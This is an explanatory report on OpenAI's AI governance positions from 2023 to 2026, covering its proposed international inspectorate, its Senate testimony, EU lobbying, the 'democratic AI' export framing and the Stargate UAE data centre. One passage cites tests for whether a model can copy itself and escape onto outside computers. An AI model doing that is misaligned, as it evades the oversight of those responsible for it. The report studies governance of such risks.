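# OpenAI and “democratic AI”: from a call for international inspection to OpenAI for Countries and Stargate UAE

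## The 2023 proposal for an international agency to inspect advanced AI

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and a group of researchers and investors founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2023 a nonprofit board still governed it. OpenAI builds frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and aims to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

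Governments can pursue containment of advanced AI, diffusion, or both. Containment means limiting, inspecting or slowing the most dangerous systems. Diffusion means deciding who receives AI and encouraging them to adopt it widely. A government might combine the two by inspecting a few dangerous systems and promoting everything else, or by denying rivals the chips it offers to allies. At a hearing on 16 May 2023, officially recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb. Altman, a witness, said he hoped for "a printing press moment", then asked Congress for the kind of controls people associate with the bomb.

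### What Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed

Six days later, Altman set out a fuller plan with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of 2023's largest corporations. Because the dangers might include threats to humanity's survival, they argued that the world could not just respond to accidents after they happened.

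Their first idea was coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with the backing of a new international organisation. A joint project would presumably absorb OpenAI itself, and a yearly limit would need an agreed measure of capability, which the three men did not offer. In proposing a limit, the post also went further than Altman had gone under oath. When Hawley raised an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on systems beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, Altman rejected a "calendar-clock pause" and said that audits and safety standards were what mattered. A yearly limit is not a pause, but it would govern the speed of development as well as its safety.

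Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also expected the world to eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects for its diversion to weapons. Any AI project above a certain threshold would be subject to an international authority. The threshold could be based on capability or on resources such as compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely a developer deployed a system, and set the level of security around it.

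They also wanted research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open question. Nobody in 2023 knew what a safe superintelligence would look like, and the inspectors would need to know that before they could test one against safety standards.

Under the proposal, companies would first volunteer to follow parts of what such an agency might one day require. Individual countries would then implement the requirements, and the international authority would follow. OpenAI did not specify dates for these steps, who would belong to the authority, or what would happen to a developer or country that refused to let inspectors in. The company returned to the idea of international limits in 2026.

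### Altman's testimony and the national step

At a Senate hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also called for safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

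Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where to set the threshold. Altman replied that an amount of compute would be easiest, though the threshold would have to change and could fall as researchers discovered more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which would be harder to define but more accurate. He suggested off the cuff that it could cover models that can manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and models that could help create novel biological agents.

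Altman himself brought up the IAEA as a precedent for something that "sounds really hard". He argued that it was feasible because few chips are good enough to train these models, their supply chain is narrow, and the United States has power over the companies, so it could set standards that other countries would need to work with. When Senator Lindsey Graham objected that no world body would get this right without dealing with China, Altman answered that it did not necessarily have to be a world organisation, provided that some set of controls had global effect. This is a weaker design than the one in the post, because American standards that spread through America's hold on chips would not give an international authority the power to inspect American companies. In the same testimony, he called US leadership critical because powerful AI should develop "with democratic values in mind".

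Graham backed licensing by an agency that could also revoke licences. Several others at the hearing had reservations. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favoured an agency, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules burden small firms so heavily that only large ones survive. Hawley expected the regulated companies to control the regulator and preferred to let injured people sue. IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, counted the IAEA among the agencies with more failures than successes, and predicted that the companies' scientists would outmatch any regulator without its own expertise. Altman worried that regulation could slow American industry enough for China to pull ahead, and that it could crush start-ups and open-source projects. He said the pressure should fall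 on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

### What the proposal left free

That last concern also shaped the post. Companies and open-source projects would remain free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The agency would focus on existential risk and leave other issues, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever considered the risks of 2023's AI systems comparable to those of other internet technologies and thought society's likely approaches to them were appropriate. Altman had similarly told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to AGI, not for the capabilities of current models.

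The proposal would have contained the most powerful systems while letting weaker ones spread. It would also have placed little or no new burden on anything OpenAI was then selling. The three men argued, reasonably, that applying heavy rules to weak systems would take attention away from dangerous ones. But a company that wanted to look responsible without immediately burdening its business would have drawn the line in the same place, and the text alone is not enough to distinguish the two motives.

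OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence even though it would need inspection. It expected the technology to lead to a much better world, with gains in education, creative work, economic growth and quality of life. It also thought that stopping development would be risky and difficult, because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls each year and the number of developers keeps rising. In its view, stopping would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

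The second reason is in some tension with the proposal for an inspectorate. If falling costs and a growing number of developers make a ban hard to enforce, they also make a threshold hard to enforce, because both require finding undeclared projects. The best reply is probably that a developer who is allowed to continue under inspection has less reason to hide than one who must stop. That helps with developers who are willing to be inspected, but does little about a government or company that expects to fail the tests.

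The post also used the language of democracy, which later became central to OpenAI's foreign policy. The three wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI ...", and that individual users should be free to adjust an AI's behaviour within those bounds. They admitted that they did not know how to arrange this. Three days later the company's nonprofit announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with democratic processes. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defines such a process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, on questions such as whether an assistant should give medical advice or how it should describe the views of public figures. According to the announcement, no single company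 "or even country" should dictate the answers.

Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the ten grants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, and the company planned to follow them with a process for collecting outside views on how its models behave. These exercises were modest, since the results did not bind OpenAI and the grants covered model behaviour but not whether to build or release a system. Still, "democratic" here described a procedure open to people in any country, whereas by 2025 OpenAI was using the word for AI built on principles it attributes to democracies.

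### How nuclear inspection works

The IAEA was established in 1957, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Its statute directs it to widen the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its own assistance does not serve military ends. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever adopted the second aim in their proposal but not the first, which is to spread the technology.

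As the IAEA describes its inspection system, which it calls "safeguards", a state reports its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare those reports with the operators' records and with what they find on site. The core method is material accountancy, which checks that the opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals the stock that inspectors measure at the end. Inspectors use tamper-proof seals and cameras to monitor facilities between visits. Routine inspections are limited to certain strategic points in a facility, but the agency may call a special inspection if a state's information is inadequate. States that accept an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, give inspectors much wider access, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two, so that the agency can also look for undeclared material.

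According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the International Atomic Energy Agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991 and reported the country to the United Nations Security Council. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify that a country's declaration is complete as well as correct. The agency can do little more by itself than refer a country to the Council. The Council decides on any sanctions, and each of its five permanent members can veto them.

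The IAEA does extensive physical inspection work, but it depends on states for access and information. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025 as nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in June that Iran had not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived American and Israeli attacks, or where it was. The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the conflict.

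### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Compute is the closest thing AI has to uranium. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which few firms can make, and a data centre that uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. An inspector could count the chips, check the power bills and compare both with the training runs a developer had declared. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought that tracking compute and energy "could go a long way", and that seems right for the training stage, at least while training stays expensive. Altman's own remark about efficient algorithms points to a limit of this approach. The same dangerous capability may need fewer chips every year, whereas better software does not reduce the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

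Accounting fails after training because a finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original. An inventory would show nothing missing. Running a copy also takes far less compute than training the model did, so a count of the largest data centres might miss it. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to rely heavily on developers' security against theft, which was among the things OpenAI wanted the international authority to regulate. The inspectorate could do nothing about weights that a developer had already published.

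The two inspectorates would also have different jobs. IAEA safeguards have the fairly narrow purpose of checking whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The authority OpenAI proposed would judge whether the technology itself was safe and could restrict its deployment. That is closer to licensing a reactor, which national regulators do rather than the IAEA. Senator Peter Welch made the comparison to reactor licensing at the hearing, and Altman called it "a great analogy".

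The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) accept safeguards under voluntary agreements, and the IAEA draws conclusions only about selected facilities there. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China. An AI agency modeled exactly on the IAEA would therefore inspect countries without frontier models most thoroughly, and the United States and China could each veto any penalty in the Security Council. To do what the post described, an agency would need powers over both countries that they have never granted to nuclear inspectors.

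### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

Within a month of the post, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) gave critics a reason to doubt the post's sincerity. The article drew on European Commission documents about the AI Act, then the most comprehensive AI legislation in the world, which *Time* magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and expressed concern that the law would class general-purpose AI systems as "high risk", which would require transparency, traceability and human oversight. That September, the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could use it for high-risk purposes.

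The white paper also opposed an amendment that would have put the label on systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It asked for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to select from, and for permission to update systems for safety reasons without a lengthy new assessment. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted the amendment and gave the makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI's influence on the outcome is harder to establish, since Google and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had lobbied for similar changes.

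OpenAI's spokesperson told Perrigo that European policymakers had requested the 2022 paper, that the company had commented on the draft at the time, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since. The company said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The timing is slightly in OpenAI's favor, because the white paper came before ChatGPT and eight months before the call for an inspectorate. But Altman still objected to the law in May 2023. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the warning.

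The two positions are compatible on paper. Both in Brussels and in the post, OpenAI wanted light rules for its existing systems and, once it began to speak of superintelligence, heavy rules for systems that did not yet exist. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now raised a stronger objection. He pointed out that OpenAI had described its existing safeguards to the officials at length and called them "industry-leading", yet resisted when lawmakers proposed to make such practices a legal minimum. The post's plan depends on countries coming to require what companies first do voluntarily, and in the first large test of that step OpenAI had argued for weaker requirements.

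## How OpenAI defined “democratic AI” and proposed to export it

On 25 July 2024 Altman published an article in the *Washington Post* titled "Who will control the future of AI?" He argued that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits and open up access to it, or authoritarian governments and movements would use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. According to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024), Altman warned that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the United States. If they succeeded, they could force companies to share user data and could build new cyberweapons.

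Altman asked for better security against the theft of AI technology, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024) lists his suggestions for these institutions: a body for AI similar to the IAEA, an investment fund for countries committed to safe development, and a nonprofit modelled on ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. Altman therefore still connected an IAEA-like body to the contest with authoritarian states, but only as one option among several.

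Altman's call for a US-led coalition to stay ahead of China is in tension with the 2023 proposal for international inspection. The authority proposed in 2023 would have covered every project above a threshold, whoever ran it, but a coalition of like-minded countries has no way to inspect China's projects. Rivalry does not rule out inspection, since the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA during the Cold War, but Altman was now asking Washington to lead one side rather than join an agency that included both.

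In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Altman wanted to make AI a "national champion", a sector that asks for subsidies on the grounds that American power depends on it. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell found it ironic that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI but not about OpenAI taking it from the people who created it. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called these measures insufficient.

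### The Economic Blueprint of January 2025

OpenAI published *AI in America*, its Economic Blueprint, on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In it, OpenAI asked the government for purchase commitments and credit support for AI infrastructure, which is some evidence for Bade's reading.

OpenAI used "democratic AI" to mean AI shaped by values the United States "has always stood for", and named three. The first was a free market with free and fair competition. The second was freedom for developers and users to direct OpenAI's tools as they see fit, in exchange for following common-sense safety standards and being held accountable when they do not. The third was preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

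This list does not require elections, independent courts or a free press. The market and user freedoms are largely the conditions under which an AI company can sell its products and customers can use them. The limit on governments is more demanding, because a state that used AI to control its citizens would violate it even if it held elections.

OpenAI's economic argument for speed relied on an estimate that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects. If the United States did not attract this money, the company argued, it would go to China-backed projects and strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's influence. OpenAI cited no outside source for the estimate and did not mention that investors might instead fund European projects, or something other than AI.

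OpenAI also wanted export policies that would let companies share frontier models securely with allies and partners, whose developers would then build on American technology. Adversaries likely to misuse or copy the models would face limits. The company also proposed a US-led international coalition to work towards shared safety standards. It presented the coalition as an alternative to a "growing patchwork of state and international regulations" that might hurt American competitiveness, and it wanted the US government to ensure that other nations and international bodies respected American standards. The coalition would mostly have carried those standards abroad, whereas the international authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have had power over American companies.

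### DeepSeek and “winning diffusion”

A week after the Blueprint, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers and whose weights anyone can download. By March the White House was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan, and Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, submitted the company's proposal on March 13. He rated R1 as at best on par with several American models, but stressed that it showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

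Lehane also argued that building on DeepSeek was dangerous because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate its models, which made them risky in critical infrastructure. He added that Chinese law could oblige DeepSeek to hand over user data. The data risk applies to people who use DeepSeek's own service. A firm that runs R1 on its own computers need not send DeepSeek anything, although it would still have to worry about a flaw that someone had planted in the model.

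Lehane expected China to spread its AI as it had spread Huawei's equipment, by pressuring countries that need technology and infrastructure money. He therefore thought export policy had to do more than keep chips out of China. The United States should be "winning diffusion", by which he meant getting as much of the world as possible to align with democratic values and build on democratic infrastructure.

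Lehane described which countries this covered with two terms from sales planning. His total addressable market, meaning everyone who could conceivably buy a product, was the whole world except China and its few allies. His serviceable addressable market, the portion a seller can realistically reach, was the countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails", and he wanted Washington to help as many of them as possible to commit. This makes it hard to separate a country's political commitment from its status as a customer, because joining the democratic side partly means building on American technology.

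### The AI diffusion rule and OpenAI's three tiers

Lehane proposed to do this by amending the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had published on 15 January 2025. The rule extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. A small group of close allies had nearly free access. Most other countries could import only a capped amount of computing power, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced the tightest restrictions. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models.

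Lehane kept the three tiers but wanted many more countries in the top one.

| Tier | Countries | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | American allies, and countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a relatively low risk of diverting chips | No national caps on compute, subject to security conditions |
| II | Countries with a history of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III | Advanced chips for buyers that meet the Tier I conditions and accept further safeguards against diversion |
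| III | China, a few countries aligned with it, and others under a US arms embargo | No access to "democratic AI systems", and strict controls on chips |

The suggested conditions for Tier I would bar data centres from supporting the military or intelligence work of Tier III countries or human rights violators. They would also ban Chinese-made equipment such as Huawei's AI chips, keep corporate control with firms headquartered in Tier I, and require protection for model weights.

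These tiers sort countries by their commitment to democratic AI and their record on diversion, but some countries fit none of them. A country that has never let chips leak to China but makes no commitment about how it will use AI does not qualify for Tier I unless it is an American ally. It does not belong in Tier II, which Lehane limited to "only those countries" with a history of diversion, or in Tier III if it is neither aligned with China nor under an arms embargo. Many non-aligned states could be in this position, and the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI's first partner government, soon raised a similar problem.

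Lehane placed allies in Tier I alongside the committed countries, so an ally that used AI to repress its own people might keep its place. He asked for a transparent process for promoting countries out of Tier II but proposed none for demoting a Tier I country that broke its commitment. He also wanted American open-source models to be readily available to developers abroad, but anyone in China could download the same files, which would defeat much of the ban on Tier III.

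Lehane's request to "eliminate country caps on compute" in Tier I is compatible with the threshold for inspection that OpenAI's leaders had proposed in 2023. The caps restricted how many chips a whole country could import, without checking what anyone did with them, while the threshold applied to a single project and would have triggered inspection. A government could abolish every cap and still inspect every large training run.

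Still, Lehane asked only for the caps to be removed. His security conditions guard against theft, diversion and misuse by hostile states, but none would require an outsider to check whether a new model was itself dangerous. Some of the tools he proposed would overlap with those international inspectors would need. He wanted Tier I governments to coordinate their security for model weights and industry to develop "hardware-enabled mechanisms", chip features that could, for instance, reveal a chip's location.

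### How the definition changed

In March, Lehane repeated the three January principles almost word for word, adding only that the standards for developers and users would be "technical". The May 2025 version is looser. When OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with national governments, its examples of democratic principles were a free market with open competition, a ban on governments using AI "to amass control", and the freedom of individuals to decide how they use and direct AI.

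The May definition no longer required users to follow safety standards in exchange for their freedom, or to answer for breaking them. It also dropped the clause against using AI to threaten or coerce other states. This second omission is more serious because the announcement was an offer to governments. A state that used AI to attack its neighbours' computer networks would violate the January definition but not, on its face, the May one.

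OpenAI may have made both cuts for brevity, since the announcement was a short web page and the principles were offered as examples. OpenAI also wrote that respect for democratic processes and human rights was critical to AI safety, which went further than the earlier lists. It now called the principles "long-standing" rather than American, perhaps because it was addressing foreign governments.

All three versions differ from what OpenAI meant by "democratic" in 2023, when it used the word for a worldwide way of making decisions that no one country would control. In March 2025, Lehane wanted countries to commit to deploying AI in line with principles "set out by the US government". In May, OpenAI used the older sense in one clause, saying it looked forward to collaborating on "global democratic input to shape AI", but it named no process for collecting that input.

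OpenAI could fairly argue that an elected government has a better mandate than a panel of 500 participants to set rules for Americans. But the principles would govern how AI is used in other countries, whose people have no vote in American elections.

### Voluntary testing in return for preemption

For the United States, OpenAI's Blueprint proposed a "defined, voluntary pathway" for developers of large language models to work with the government on designing evaluations, testing models and exchanging information. In return, federal law would preempt, or override, state rules on the types of risks that the same national security agencies handled. Lehane's March version made participation "purely voluntary and optional" and added liability protections. His example of state legislation to preempt was SB 1047, which covered the safety of the largest models and which California's governor had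 vetoed in 2024. Lehane acknowledged that preemption would require an act of Congress.

This exchange would have favoured the companies. State laws are mandatory, but developers could have declined the federal tests, and neither proposal would have required them to withhold a model that failed. In 2023 Altman had asked for mandatory licences, and OpenAI had treated voluntary measures as a first step towards national requirements. The 2025 proposals kept the voluntary measures but would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements, without creating federal ones to replace them.

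OpenAI argued in its defence that state laws would do harm and that the federal government was better placed to act. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year, although most bills never become law. He argued that a patchwork of rules would burden American companies, while states would find it harder to enforce them against Chinese ones. OpenAI added that only the federal government could bring in experts with access to classified intelligence about threats. That is a strong argument for federal testing, particularly of whether models could help people make weapons, but it doesn't justify making the tests optional. A single mandatory federal standard would get rid of the patchwork just as well.

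### What the government did

In May 2025, two months after Lehane's submission, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. The department never enforced the rule, but removed it from its regulations only in November 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescission eliminated both the caps that OpenAI disliked and the tiers in which it had wanted to reward a democratic commitment.

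In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for exporting American AI to all countries willing to join an American AI alliance. This resembles "winning diffusion", but with a looser test for entry. On 23 July Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. The department launched it on 21 October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, covering everything from chips and cloud services to models and applications. No Chinese company may belong to a group, and the packages must exclude Chinese technology from every key layer, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Lehane had suggested a similar equipment ban for data centres in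 Tier I.

The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) says 19 companies anchor them. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the administration was also expected to designate OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026). Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Designation does not guarantee financing.

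It is unclear how much the programme will change. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that it could become a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The technology think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), had told the department that OpenAI and others were already making such deals without help. It also advised officials to sell American AI on its economic and security benefits and to avoid "values-based framing", which OpenAI had been using. Many buyers do not want to side with either Washington or Beijing. Countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong reasons to hedge between the two, according to IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*.

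The government also took more control over models than OpenAI had requested. Lehane had written that controls on model weights, "if any", should leave room to promote American models abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, relying partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI agreed the same month to let the administration screen the users of a new OpenAI model. Such screening is a form of containment, but it is run by one government and does not establish whether the model is safe.

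The chip rules of November 2026 sort countries mainly by the risk that China will benefit. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, wherever it is, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. They also need one to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

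That same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI in general, not superintelligence in OpenAI's sense. The department may have good security reasons for treating Qatar, a hereditary monarchy, differently from Brazil and Indonesia, which elect their governments, but a commitment to democracy was evidently not the deciding factor.

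## OpenAI for Countries and Stargate UAE

In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a programme to build AI data centres. According to *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025), the programme aims to direct hundreds of billions of dollars into infrastructure. Its first campus is in Abilene, Texas. On 7 May OpenAI extended the programme abroad with OpenAI for Countries, saying that many governments had asked for their own Stargates.

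### What OpenAI offered and what it kept

OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres in their own countries and to give their citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture. It would also help raise a national start-up fund from local money and its own, and keep improving the security and safety controls for its models. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI would coordinate the partnerships with the US government, and aimed to begin with ten projects with individual countries or regions.

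The company also promised its partners "sovereign AI", which usually means AI capacity that a country hosts or controls, though hosting and controlling are quite different. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a forum in Malaysia that month, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering."

OpenAI said in a security document for the programme that nobody would get access to its models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval. It would evaluate the risks of each new model before deploying it, and it warned that some advanced models might be too dangerous for some sites under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A country could therefore pay for a data centre and still not receive the newest model. One of the programme's three guiding principles was to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure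 in America.

These controls make sense as protection against theft, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a model was safe enough to deploy and how much security it needed. In 2023 its leaders had wanted an international authority to have power over both decisions.

A local data centre keeps a country's data on its own soil, which OpenAI counted as support for data sovereignty. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can still demand data that American providers store abroad. Lehane had raised a similar worry about Chinese law and DeepSeek. American courts offer more protection than Chinese ones, but the host country controls neither.

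The US government decides which chips a partner may import, and in June 2026 it showed, by restricting access to Anthropic's model, that it could also cut off foreign users of an American model. Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati AI company G42, suggested at the Malaysian forum that governments facing prohibitive costs could use open-source models for particular purposes, such as public services. A government that holds a model's weights can keep running it whatever OpenAI or the US government decides, although it may have to settle for a weaker model.

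### What countries have signed

By December 2026 OpenAI's agreements with governments ranged from a data centre under construction to statements of intent. Stargate UAE, the first partnership, is a computing site. After talks with President Javier Milei's government, OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) reported that the company Sur Energy was leading a project in Argentina that might become Latin America's first Stargate site. OpenAI presented this as a hope rather than a decision to build. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that George Osborne, who runs the countries programme, has also courted Canada for data centres.

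Several other agreements concern access to OpenAI's products. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot. Greece signed a memorandum to bring ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, into secondary education and to give start-ups credits for OpenAI's technology, according to Reuters' *Greece, OpenAI agree deal to boost innovation in schools, small businesses* (2025).

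OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry, including a laboratory for applied AI, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. Under the May 2025 offer, by contrast, partner countries were to put money into OpenAI's projects.

Chile's agreement of 17 November 2026 is much weaker. Its science ministry and OpenAI will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, training civil servants and mentoring start-ups. The memorandum is not binding and, in OpenAI's words, sets "no investment or purchasing commitment". The two sides have not yet agreed what each will provide. Constantin reports that the Commerce Department's export programme, in which OpenAI is now an anchor partner, backs the agreement.

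The goal of ten projects is therefore a poor measure of progress, because if the Chilean memorandum counts as a project, OpenAI could reach ten without building anything.

### The Abu Dhabi site and its terms

On 15 May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cover ten square miles and have five gigawatts of capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later OpenAI and its partners announced that the campus's first gigawatt would be Stargate UAE, with 200 megawatts due to start in 2026. The partners are G42, Oracle, SoftBank, the chip designer Nvidia and the network equipment maker Cisco.

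The Emirates would also invest in Stargate's American sites and become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. In the announcement, OpenAI promised people across the country access to its technology but did not mention a price. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reported that an enhanced version of ChatGPT would be free.

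Control of the site is split between G42, which pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle, which operate the data centre. G42 probably also owns the chips, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. The Commerce Department reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

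*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the cost of the gigawatt at $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates it at $37.9 billion.

Washington had restricted exports of advanced technology to the Emirates because of their close ties to China, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. To get Nvidia's chips, the Emirates agreed to cut those ties in AI and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. They also promised measures against diversion and agreed to work with Washington on stricter identity checks for customers. The US government has since approved exports of advanced chips to G42, according to UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*. Epoch AI infers from reported agreements that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

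### Whether the first 200 megawatts are running

The first phase was probably still not running in mid-November 2026. In December 2025 the builders were aiming for the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By June the target for the campus's first phase was the end of the year (TradeArabia, 2026, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*). In late October G42 still expected the 200 megawatts to start in 2026 but had given no date (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*).

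On 18 November Epoch AI listed the site as under construction with no working capacity, and projected that the first two buildings would start operating in December. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so the projection is based on the pace of construction in November 2025. Epoch AI saw no clear sign then of work on further buildings. Its median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

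OpenAI's models already run on chips in Emirati data centres, where they serve a government pilot in Abu Dhabi. The official account of the pilot does not identify the data centres, so the pilot is not evidence that Stargate UAE has opened.

### The Iranian threat

The war that began in February 2026 exposed a risk of military attack that the original terms did not address. Iran responded to American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map purporting to show its location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

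In September six people told Reuters that the Emirates were revising the plan, according to The Straits Times. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single five-gigawatt campus. The first phase would stay where it is, with added protection. Officials were considering air defences and underground construction, and might put the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. G42 said that work was going as planned, though it continuously reviewed the project's details. OpenAI reported "good progress".

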